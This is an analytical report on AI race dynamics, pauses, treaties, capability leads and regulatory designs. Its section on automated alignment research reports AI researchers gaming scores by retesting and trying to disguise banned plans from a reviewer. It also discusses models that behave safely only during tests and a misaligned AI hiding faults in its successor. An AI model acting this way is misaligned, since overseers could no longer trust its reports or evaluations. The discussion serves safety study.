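Self-interest better explains why most of the pauses followed attacks. In the racing models, companies cut precautions partly because other people suffer much of the harm from an accident. But a developer whose agents break into another company also has to pay for an investigation, answer to the public and face possible legal action, so stopping to repair the system can be good business. If self-interest is the main reason for pauses, companies will respond to visible accidents but do much less about dangers that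 haven't yet caused any harm. Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that self-interest isn't the only reason, because nothing had gone wrong to prompt it.

The best explanation is that the companies' restraint was real but limited to precautions that didn't threaten their competitive position. Share sales explain the least. The pauses show that companies in a close race can stop valuable work for days or weeks, which is more than the simplest models of a race predict. They don't show that a company would keep a precaution that was likely to make it lose the race, and the fact that Anthropic and OpenAI have rewritten policies suggests that it might not.

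January 2027 will bring a better test. According to UA.News, Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by then. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company has also promised a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January. If a rival releases a stronger model in the meantime and Anthropic still waits, it will have accepted a risk to its position that neither company clearly accepted in 2026.

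## When strict limits are abandoned or overtaken

If a careful company keeps waiting while its rivals carry on, a less careful one may build the first dangerous system. Some critics conclude that very strict limits on AI can make a takeover more likely. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Strict limits bind careful developers most, because careful developers are the likeliest to obey them.
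2. Other developers never accept the limits, or abandon them once they become costly.
3. Those developers reach dangerous capability before the limits have bought enough safety.
4. A milder regime would therefore have been safer.

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) predicted that if one or more Western countries stopped AI research, illegal labs would use computers in countries without a pause. The researchers who cared least about safety would work for foreign companies, perhaps without leaving home, and foreign governments would try to leap ahead while they could. Safety research would also suffer, because officials would have to check whether each project made AI more capable, and researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4. The limit on models is a weaker objection now, because today's agents give researchers far more to study. Amodei gives this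 as one reason to slow down now.

Even if all three premises are true, a strict limit is worse than a mild one only if it fails often enough and its failure does enough damage. Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that a strict limit would cut the risk of takeover to 5% if it held, and a mild one to 12%. If either fails, a careless outsider builds the first dangerous system, with a 40% risk. The strict limit has a 60% chance of holding and the mild one 90%. The total risks are then

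strict: 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19%

mild: 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 40% = 14.8%

The mild limit is safer in this example, but the strict one would be safer if it had more than a 72% chance of holding, or if a failed limit left people no worse off than a race without limits. If that race carried a 20% risk, the total risk would be 11% with the strict limit and 12.8% with the mild one. Which limit is safer therefore depends heavily on how limits fail and what state the world is in afterwards.

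### Four ways a limit can fail

| Failure | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Members defect | A country that signed a treaty trains a large model in secret | Inspections and penalties |
| Political support collapses | A new government repeals the limit | Rules that still let people benefit from safer AI |
| Customers switch | Businesses buy from a less restricted developer | Precautions that take away less usefulness |
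| Outsiders overtake | A country that never signed builds the most capable AI | Control over the supply of chips |

Stricter limits make cheating more rewarding, because a small hidden project can take the lead only if everyone else has nearly stopped. Carlsmith worries most about research on algorithms, the methods that determine how much a developer can do with a given amount of computing. Inspectors can look for a huge data centre, but a small team with a modest supply of chips is much harder to find. Each government may continue this research because it can't rule out that the others are doing the same.

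Political support for a limit could collapse because people want it for different reasons. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue* (2026), discusses a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop data centre construction. Its potential supporters worry about jobs, the environment, the power of technology companies and much else, and Leicht thinks almost all of these causes have bigger lobbies than the prevention of catastrophe. If negotiators have to compromise, they might keep the restrictions on releasing AI and drop those on developing it inside companies. People would then forgo many of the benefits while much of the takeover risk remained. Leicht also expects moderate politicians to attack the pause to look sensible, and notes that some Democrats called the bill "idiocy" within hours.

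But restrictions with serious downsides often last a long time. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) points out that repealing a regulation is usually harder than passing it. The coalition that won a ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry opposing it probably has less money and influence than before. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

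Critics also fear that strict limits could last forever. Belrose thinks a global pause is unlikely to happen, but that if it did, the government needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. People who vote for a limit may not know whether it will collapse or become permanent.

Customers switch products when a precaution takes away more than they would lose by switching. Drug researchers whose biology questions Fable 5 refused, for example, had a reason to try less restricted models. Switching does much more harm to a company that restricts itself than to an industry in which the law restricts everyone. It doesn't by itself make any AI more dangerous, but it moves money and influence towards less careful developers.

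Countries outside a pause can overtake its members even if every member complies. Leicht argues that after a US-only pause, computing power, investment and talent would gather elsewhere and progress would resume, probably beyond the reach of democratic governments. A treaty could prevent this, but he thinks a single country that refused to join would become the obvious place to build advanced AI. Politicians could pass a domestic ban long before diplomats finished a treaty, so he thinks the bad version of a pause, a US-only one, is the most likely.

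### The jump when limits end

An overhang is the gap between the AI the rules permit and the AI developers could build with available chips and methods. If chips keep improving during a pause, capability could jump when the pause ends. Researchers would then have little time to study each level of capability before the next one arrived, which could make the period after the pause more dangerous than steady progress.

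The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. Belrose assumes that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, so it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty, but only 1.3-fold in one year and 1.7-fold in two. A short pause would therefore create little hardware overhang.

Better algorithms could contribute far more than cheaper hardware to a jump in AI capabilities after a training ban ends. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If research continued at that rate through a five-year ban, the computing needed would fall about 180-fold, while cheaper hardware would contribute a factor of four. Progress would probably be slower if researchers couldn't test their ideas on large models, but a limit on training that leaves research alone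 could still lead to a large jump when it ends.

AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for overhangs, cases where a technology improved steadily, stopped for an outside reason such as a war or a law, and then improved unusually fast when development resumed. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and didn't really resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. The record then rose very rapidly for two years, although it didn't quite return to the earlier trend. Engineers had been improving jet engines for aircraft throughout the gap. A comment on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* suggests the growth of the US navy between the world wars as a possible partial case, but other great powers' navies don't show the same pattern.

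Overhangs may be rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely, and because investors and skilled workers leave a field that might stay illegal. A pause in AI could also slow chip development, since chipmakers would lose sales to AI companies, which buy a large share of the most advanced chips. By contrast, a pause in racing did nothing to slow jet engine development because racing teams buy hardly any jet engines. This evidence makes a large jump in capability less likely than critics suggest, but one is still possible because developers may be able to turn extra computing into capability more directly than carmakers could use a better engine. Governments could reduce the danger by lifting a limit in stages.

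### How much time a lead buys

The third premise, that rivals get there too soon, is partly a matter of arithmetic. If a leader slows down and its closest rival doesn't, the rival draws level after

lead / share of speed given up

If a developer with a four-month lead works 20% slower than its rival, the rival catches up after 20 months (4 / 0.2). If the developer works at half its rival's speed, the lead lasts eight months. If it stops completely, the lead is gone after four months.

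In all three cases the leader gains the same four months for safety work, but it uses them at different times. Suppose the leader would reach dangerous capability in 12 months at full speed, and the rival in 16. If the leader works 20% slower, it gets there after 15 months and has used three of its four months along the way. If it works at full speed and then pauses, it can spend almost all four months on the finished system. Pausing is better if researchers learn most from the most advanced models, as Bostrom assumes, but it also leaves the leader with a dangerous system and very little time.

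Whether four months is enough depends on how much safety work is left. If the leader needs 15 months in total, it can finish before the rival arrives at month 16. If it needs 24, the rival arrives eight months before it finishes, however the leader schedules its own work. The third premise is therefore true of a developer acting alone whenever the remaining work would take longer than its lead allows. It may be false of a regime that also slows the rival. At half speed, the rival would need 32 months, and the leader would have time to finish.

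Limits on chips are the most plausible way to slow an unwilling rival. If everyone else has stopped, an outsider with less computing power can catch up by improving its algorithms. With the estimate that Carlsmith uses, the time it needs in months is

8 × log₂(leader's computing / outsider's computing)

An outsider with a tenth of the leader's computing catches up in about 27 months, and one with a hundredth in about 53. These figures are very uncertain. The eight-month estimate behind them has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, so the outsider with a tenth of the computing could be anywhere from 17 to 47 months behind. A pause might slow the outsider's research by depriving it of chips for experiments, while AI that does research could speed it up.

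This gives some support to the case for milder limits. If members kept improving their own algorithms at half the outsider's rate, the outsider would take 53 months to catch up instead of 27. But members would also keep moving towards dangerous capability, so the extra time would help only if their safety research kept pace. Carlsmith recommends rules that apply again at each new level of capability, and acknowledges that members might have to change their standards if unapproved projects were catching up.

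### How far behind the followers are

The best evidence about actual leads comes from comparing models' test scores. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points.

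Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in the same week as Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4. But the uncertainty ranges of the two April models overlap, so the index gives only a rough estimate of the gap between them.

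In July Moonshot announced a much larger model, Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests whose results Moonshot published, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Moonshot chose those tests, so the results may favor its model.

Other measures give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. One possible reason is that developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

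A lag also measures only how long ago a closed model first reached an open model's level, not how far the open model is behind the strongest one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long GLM-5.2's maker will need to reach that score.

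For a forecast about takeover, these estimates leave out even more:

- They cover released models, and a company's private systems may be well ahead of its products.
- They measure skill at tests, not the computing power needed to run huge numbers of agents.
- They don't show how near any developer is to AI that could take over.
- They describe followers who have a leader to learn from, and don't show how fast those followers would move on their own.

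The estimates also predate GPT-6 Astra and the autumn pauses, but they are still good enough to show that US companies can pause alone only briefly before losing their lead. If only US companies had stopped in mid-2026 and Chinese companies had kept up their pace, the Chinese companies would probably have caught up within a year. The extra year or two of safety work that Amodei hoped for would have required some restraint in China too.

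### Why rivals might not overtake

A follower that depends on the leader for part of its speed can still overtake the leader during a pause, though by less than an independent follower would. It may read the leader's papers, hire its staff, or use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Suppose a follower is four months behind and gets half of its progress this way. If the leader stops for a year, the follower needs about four months to catch up, because it can still learn from the leader's existing models. After that it has nobody to copy, so it works at half speed and finishes the year four months ahead. If it had been fully independent, it would have finished eight months ahead.

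Countries that want restraint have some power over those that don't, because the most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them, and TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures them. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could use this supply chain to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI that could end the world, but he doubts that it could do so for decades. Leicht adds that export controls don't affect the chips other countries already own, and that supply chains can move.

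Rivals also have a selfish reason for caution. Grace argues that every rational government should fear losing power to AI systems whose goals nobody can check. Countries can reach similar policies without a treaty, as they have on human cloning and genetic modification. China, for example, imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. But cloning offers a country much less money and military power than advanced AI would. Belrose makes a similar objection to comparing AI with chemical weapons, which most countries have been willing to give up.

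As in the stag hunt, predicting that a rival will defect can help to make it happen. The physicist Leo Szilard had opposed publishing research that might lead to a nuclear bomb. But according to *Are you really in a race?*, he joined the American bomb project because he believed it was racing Hitler. Germany turned out to be far from building a bomb. His fear was reasonable given what he knew, since German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and wrongly assuming that Germany was far behind could have been disastrous. Better information about Germany's progress would have helped him more than general advice to be hopeful.

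A developer that falls behind can still make the winner safer. In Grace's simple model, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival spends nothing on safety. A developer that puts all its effort into safety cuts its chance of winning from 50% to zero, but half of its safety work carries over to the rival. In the model, the developer should still do this. If the shared work halves the risk of doom, the risk falls to 3.5%. The result depends on the rival using the research and on how bad its victory would be in other ways. If nothing carried over, the developer would give up its influence and the risk would stay at 7%.

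### Binding outsiders by treaty or sabotage

Scher and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty to halt further AI progress. According to Carlsmith, they imagine the United States and China both wanting the treaty and pushing other countries to join. If those two agreed and brought in the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines, they could refuse to supply any country that stayed out. Members could report and inspect each other's data centres, or close some of them. Carlsmith suggests they could even build approved data centres in places that are easy to attack, so that a country that expelled the inspectors couldn't protect its project for long.

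A treaty's cap on computing, like Aguirre's caps, would have to fall as algorithms improved, by about 65% a year if the eight-month estimate is right. The alternative is to police research as well as computing. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be confident of finding every secret project would itself be frightening.

A treaty that only banned new AI systems would also withhold their benefits for as long as it lasted. Someone would have to examine new systems before approving them, which may mean seeing a country's most valuable secrets. Within one country, a regulator can do this without competing to build AI, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. An international body would employ people from rival countries, and each government would expect its secrets to leak. Leaked methods could help the illegal projects that the treaty is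 supposed to stop. Carlsmith considers this a serious obstacle for any treaty that keeps rivals as equal partners.

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) describe a way to restrain outsiders without a treaty. Countries that fear a rival's AI project can sabotage it, or threaten to, and this may deter everyone from racing ahead. Carlsmith sees an advantage in that this could grow naturally out of existing rivalries, without a new institution. But he thinks it looks dangerously unstable, because it works only while countries can't defend their projects. The attackers would also have to know where a project is and how advanced it is. If they bombed a data centre, the victim might retaliate, and a war between great powers could itself be catastrophic.

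Sabotage is also a poor way to secure the benefits of advanced AI. A country might attack a rival's safe system as readily as a dangerous one, because safe superintelligence would still give its owner enormous power. To get past a standoff, the rivals would eventually have to agree on which projects to leave alone, which would require some of the same inspections as a treaty.

One of Carlsmith's main worries about international restraint is that it could concentrate power. If rivals can't trust a neutral body with their secrets, they may move towards a single joint project, or one country may use AI to gain military supremacy and impose the rules on everyone else. Either could prevent an AI takeover and still leave a few people with more power than anyone has ever had. Dividing oversight among several bodies and giving their powers an expiry date would help. An unrestricted race could also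 concentrate power if one company or government won it. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* questions the bleaker predictions because limits on other technologies haven't led to a vast expansion of global government, though none of those limits had to hold back something that every major power wanted this much.

### Three earlier attempts at restraint

In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combine genetic material from different organisms. Scientists feared they might accidentally create a biological hazard. The next year, at a conference at Asilomar in California, they replaced the halt with strict guidelines that prohibited some experiments and set precautions for others. AI Impacts reports that some of these guidelines have since been loosened but that the rules remain stricter than before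 1974. None of the four failures occurred. The halt was short, scientists knew what would follow it, and few of them had much to lose by waiting. A company that has spent billions on a data centre has far more to lose, so Asilomar is better evidence for moving quickly from a pause to workable rules than for whether a long pause in AI would last.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was stricter, banning the development and possession of an entire class of weapons. It had no effective system of inspection, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years after signing. Still, *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that such agreements matter even when countries violate them. Scientists couldn't admit to working on these weapons, and hardly any state claimed to have them, which probably reduced the weapons' influence on world affairs. This is less reassuring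 for AI, because a secret stock of anthrax does no harm in storage, while a single secret AI project could cause a takeover as soon as it built a misaligned system capable of one.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an even stricter American plan for atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, inspect every country, and punish violations, and no government could veto the penalty. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to surrender its veto. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

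The Baruch plan was never adopted because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over the order of the steps. The United States wanted to keep its lead until controls were in place, and the Soviet Union wouldn't accept controls while it was behind. A US–Chinese agreement on AI could easily stall over the same disagreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, was less demanding. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and let the others have nuclear power. Almost every country joined, and only nine have nuclear weapons today.

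This is the best historical support for the claim that a milder regime can be safer, although by 1968 both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals and wanted to stop other countries from getting them. It is harder to apply to AI, because a treaty that let several countries keep building increasingly capable systems would still leave several chances of a takeover. Governments decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and so far they have deterred one another from doing so, whereas a misaligned superintelligence could act without its owner's approval.

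## Ways to make precautions affordable and binding

A limit on AI is more likely to last if it places little burden on developers, or if their rivals have to obey it too. These conditions roughly match Christiano's two responses to the safety tax (the added burden of making AI safe), which are to reduce it and to pay it. Making precautions less burdensome helps only if developers want to take them. Binding rules also apply to unwilling developers, but they work only where a government can enforce them.

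### Sharing techniques with rivals

When a company publishes a safety technique, its rivals can use it without repeating the research. The company loses a possible advantage, but it is safer if its rivals' AI is less likely to take over. Publishing is part of the strategy that Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". Another part is competition for staff. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies want to hire the same people, so they become more interested in the practice.

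This costs almost nothing and needs no regulator, but it has little effect on a company whose recruits don't care about safety. Amodei's evidence is also his own recollection. OpenAI matched his September promise on outside evaluators, but Musk and Hassabis did not. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race, and that even its standards are far too low.

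### AI that does safety research

Carlsmith wants AI to do more alignment research, largely because he considers human researchers too scarce and slow. If AI could do this work, the research needed to make a model safe would be much cheaper.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on problems that researchers already know how to measure. Two of the three work with Anthropic, and they used its model Claude Opus 4.8 as the researcher. Its job was to correct ten faults in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters:

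- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief
- giving in to jailbreaks
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document
- power-seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored
- concealing uncertainty

For each fault, five AI researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read the literature, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it where the other four could read it. The AI researchers were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions.

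The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Chen and colleagues combined the scores from the tests for each fault with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on all of them. If there were two tests, a method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on one and 20% on the other would score √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%, while one that achieved 80% and 0% would score zero.

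For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a test that the AI researchers knew nothing about. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they usually worked in conversations where another AI tried to provoke the fault.

For comparison, 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the AI took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Giving the AI a human idea to start from didn't improve its results.

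The contest favoured the AI because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The AI's result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its success was probably luck. But an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human. At those rates, five AI researchers working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of the chips, while one human working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

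This is good evidence that AI can make one kind of safety research much cheaper, but weaker evidence that the resulting models remain just as useful. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but their check could miss a small loss, and they didn't measure other skills.

The method also depends on a good test for the fault, and unnoticed faults have no test. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for several days. If each trial took three days, the AI researchers couldn't finish even one in 48 hours. Chen and colleagues worry that safety may therefore improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure.

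### Trusting AI to make AI safe

If AI does the safety research, people have to trust one AI to help make another trustworthy. A misaligned AI could leave a dangerous fault in its successor and report that it had fixed the problem. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue that the danger is greatest in work that humans struggle to judge, because they may not notice the AI's errors.

Even in easily measured work, 39 of the experiment's 1,601 attempts (2.4%) involved cheating. In most of these, the AI retested the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best came from cheating. The reviewer and the AI researchers were both Claude Opus 4.8, so the reviewer may have had the same blind spots as the researchers. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught,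 and the researchers weren't trying hard to hide it.

One possible solution is for an AI that people already trust to work on a slightly stronger one. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated test of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for such a short effort, but Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on this kind of test. The unfinished model had also already had some alignment training, and was only two points ahead of Sonnet 5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

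Getting to superintelligence this way might take many steps. If each step had an independent 5% chance of passing on a serious hidden fault, the chance of at least one such fault over ten steps would be about 40%. Humans would need ways to check the work without relying on the previous AI. Even if the research succeeded, rivals wouldn't have to use it, and they could use their own AI researchers to increase capability instead.

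### Rules for every competitor

When the law requires every company to take a precaution, no company falls behind the others by taking it. This is why Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international agreements, though he is fairly pessimistic about both. He thinks AI companies should have to make a case for safety at least as detailed as those required for nuclear power and commercial flight. He also thinks it should be illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party has certified that it meets clear standards.

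Such rules would have to cover more than finished products. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that companies hadn't released the models behind the summer's cyberattacks. A law that applied only at release would not have covered those models. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research. This would probably cost more than checking releases, because experiments far outnumber releases.

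Liability for harm lets companies decide which precautions to take, but a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $5 billion. It would refuse to spend $20 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though that would be well worth it for society. After a takeover, there might be no court to make anyone pay. Liability is therefore better suited to accidents such as a break-in at another company than to the worst outcomes.

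### What the price of computing does to safety

Governments could also influence developers through the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who divide their computing between performance and safety:

performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α / performance^θ

A and B measure how productive a developer is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. θ is the safety tax, or how much harder it is to make a system safe as its performance improves. A developer with a safety score of s has an s/(1 + s) chance of avoiding disaster, so a score of 4 gives an 80% chance. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning, but a disaster hurts everyone.

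Suppose two identical developers both have a score of 4, so the chance that neither causes a disaster is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Computing then gets cheaper, and each buys twice as much and divides it as before. If α and β are both 0.5, the result depends on θ:

| Safety tax (θ) | New safety score | Chance that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.76 | 68% |
| 1 | 4 | 64% |
| 2 | 2.83 | 55% |

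In general, for identical developers, more expensive computing makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. A tax on chips could therefore make AI either safer or more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues note that there is much less research on how safety improves with computing than on how performance does, so a government wouldn't know which effect to expect.

A government could subsidise computing for one developer instead of changing its price for everyone. If the subsidy is large enough, the other developers can hardly compete, and the favoured one can afford to spend heavily on safety. In the model, this can bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as the government likes. But unless the safety tax is low, a small subsidy can increase the danger, because the favoured developer uses some of the cheaper computing to compete harder.

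Subsidising careful developers can fail in the same way. In the model, a careful developer is one that believes safety is expensive to achieve. Subsidising a developer that is much more careful than its rivals usually reduces the danger, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful often increases it. The government would have to know how careful each company is, and every company has a reason to exaggerate.

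When the safety tax is high, helping a weaker developer catch up can also be a mistake, because close rivals cut more precautions. It is often safer to subsidise the more productive developer and let it pull ahead.

The model leaves out staff and data, and its developers can't enter or leave the race. The most reliable subsidy works by giving one company an overwhelming lead, which could produce the concentration of power that Carlsmith fears. The subsidy would also do little to restrain a foreign rival with its own supply of chips.

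### Penalties for everyone or only for promise-breakers

Penalties for unsafe work can make society worse off if they prevent risks worth taking, though they seem simpler than subsidies. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) show this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using the same kind of race as the online experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. Careful developers move at speed 1, while those that ignore precautions move at speed s and have a probability r of losing everything they gain.

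If the prize is much larger than the other costs and benefits, two safe developers share a gain of 1 per round and two unsafe ones share an expected gain of (1 − r)s. The unsafe pair does better if

r < 1 − 1/s

But in the model, developers copy whatever has worked for others, and an unsafe developer can also win by overtaking a safe one, so developers tend to end up unsafe whenever r is below 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development (s = 1.5), the two limits on r are 33% and 78%.

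| Risk of losing everything | Better for the group | What developers end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33–78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Penalties are useful when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Below 33%, they make the group worse off by discouraging faster progress that would have been worth the risk. A regulator could avoid this by applying penalties only within that range, but it would have to know the risk in advance.

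Han and colleagues propose letting developers promise each other to take precautions. The promise counts only if both make it. Either the other developer or an outside institution can then punish anyone who breaks it. Developers who don't promise can take risks without punishment, but careful developers no longer hold back when competing with them. In the model, this makes development safer in the middle range than punishment alone does, while still allowing worthwhile risks when r is low.

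This result is less useful for preventing takeover, because the model counts only what the developers lose. Suppose a disaster also harms outsiders by h times the gain from safe development. Ignoring precautions is then better for society only if

r < (s − 1)/(s + h)

If s is 1.5 and the harm to outsiders is ten times the gain, the limit falls from 33% to about 4%. If the harm is a hundred times the gain, the limit is about 0.5%. Very few risks of takeover would be worth taking, so letting a developer refuse to promise would be a serious weakness.

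But the model suggests a better way to write promises. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause didn't depend on its rivals promising the same, and the company faced no outside penalty for dropping it. A promise that took effect when Anthropic's main rivals joined, with a regulator to punish anyone who broke it, would have been easier to keep.

### Permission to take the next step

Carlsmith favours limits that let developers proceed once they meet a safety standard, while some supporters of restraint would prefer to stop nearly all AI development indefinitely. He thinks an indefinite halt focuses on stopping dangerous work, but a good system of limits should also allow the safety research that the delay is meant to make time for, and approve new AI systems when they are safe enough. A developer is also more likely to accept a limit if it knows what it must do to proceed.

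Critics reply that nobody knows how to write the standard. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists and regulators can't reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. Companies could then continue dangerous work with official approval.

The value of approval depends on how good the tests are. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of them but also wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. A model that passes still has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the dangerous models learn to behave safely during the test, so that it catches only 20% of them, that chance rises to 47%, and it would be reckless to allow the next step on the basis of the test.

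This is a strong argument against approving models now, but not against conditional permission itself. The effect of poor tests depends on who has the burden of proof. Carlsmith's proposal puts it on companies, so if no test can prove that a system is safe, the rule works like a ban until somebody invents a better test. If a regulator instead had to prove that a system is dangerous, it couldn't do so with the same poor tests, and the system would be allowed.

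Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a law that combines the two approaches. Common Dreams reports that the law would pause advanced AI development until the government had comprehensive rules, and permanently ban AI that surpasses human intelligence. Congress could lift the ban by passing another law, but progress in safety research would not lift it automatically.

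People could also prepare for a halt without agreeing yet on when to start it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes a plan in which countries first develop the ability to monitor and restrict AI, and might later use that ability to stop frontier development. Carlsmith supports a similar idea, which he calls "building the brakes".

### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests for AI models, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). He went further in a November essay, proposing five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*).

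| Principle | What the law would require | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train or internally use a new frontier model, and report serious incidents | A report can satisfy the law and reveal little |
| Testing and audits | Officials or licensed outsiders test models, and regulators can block their training, use or release | The tests miss a danger, or regulators don't act |
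| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do | Companies withhold information to protect trade secrets |
| Speed limit | Companies wait 60–90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work | Progress is still too fast |
| Pacing | Companies can't train or use models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety | The levels are too high, or nobody can measure safety well enough |

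Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments but doesn't see how to write a requirement for one that companies couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's SB 53 in addition to its own policy. He also wants Amodei to explain how tests and audits could force a company to change its plans.

The speed limit, the most unusual of the five principles, aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement. A 60-day wait would allow at most six generations of AI a year, each helping to build the next, and a 90-day wait would allow at most four. If every generation doubled the speed of research, research could still become 64 times faster in a year with a 60-day wait and 16 times faster with a 90-day wait. These are upper limits, because training also takes time, but they support a criticism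 by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who told TechCrunch, as quoted by Common Dreams, that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

A company would lose less than the full 60 or 90 days of progress, because its staff and older models could keep working. It might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none large enough to count as a "much more capable" model. It could also get around the rule by describing work as safety research, since some safety techniques make models more useful.

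Anthropic's waiting period is only 14 days, though Amodei said it could grow, according to The Straits Times. It is reasonable for a company to accept a longer wait only if its rivals have to wait too, but the 14-day period shows how far voluntary action falls short of what Amodei thinks is needed. Diario TI reports that he calls Anthropic's voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

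Critics also question whether Anthropic will support such a law. Common Dreams quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI, who agrees with much of the essay but says Anthropic has backed only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and prevented the government from blocking dangerous models unless catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei says passing as much of his plan as possible will be one of his top priorities. Anthropic's response to an actual bill will be better evidence than either statement.

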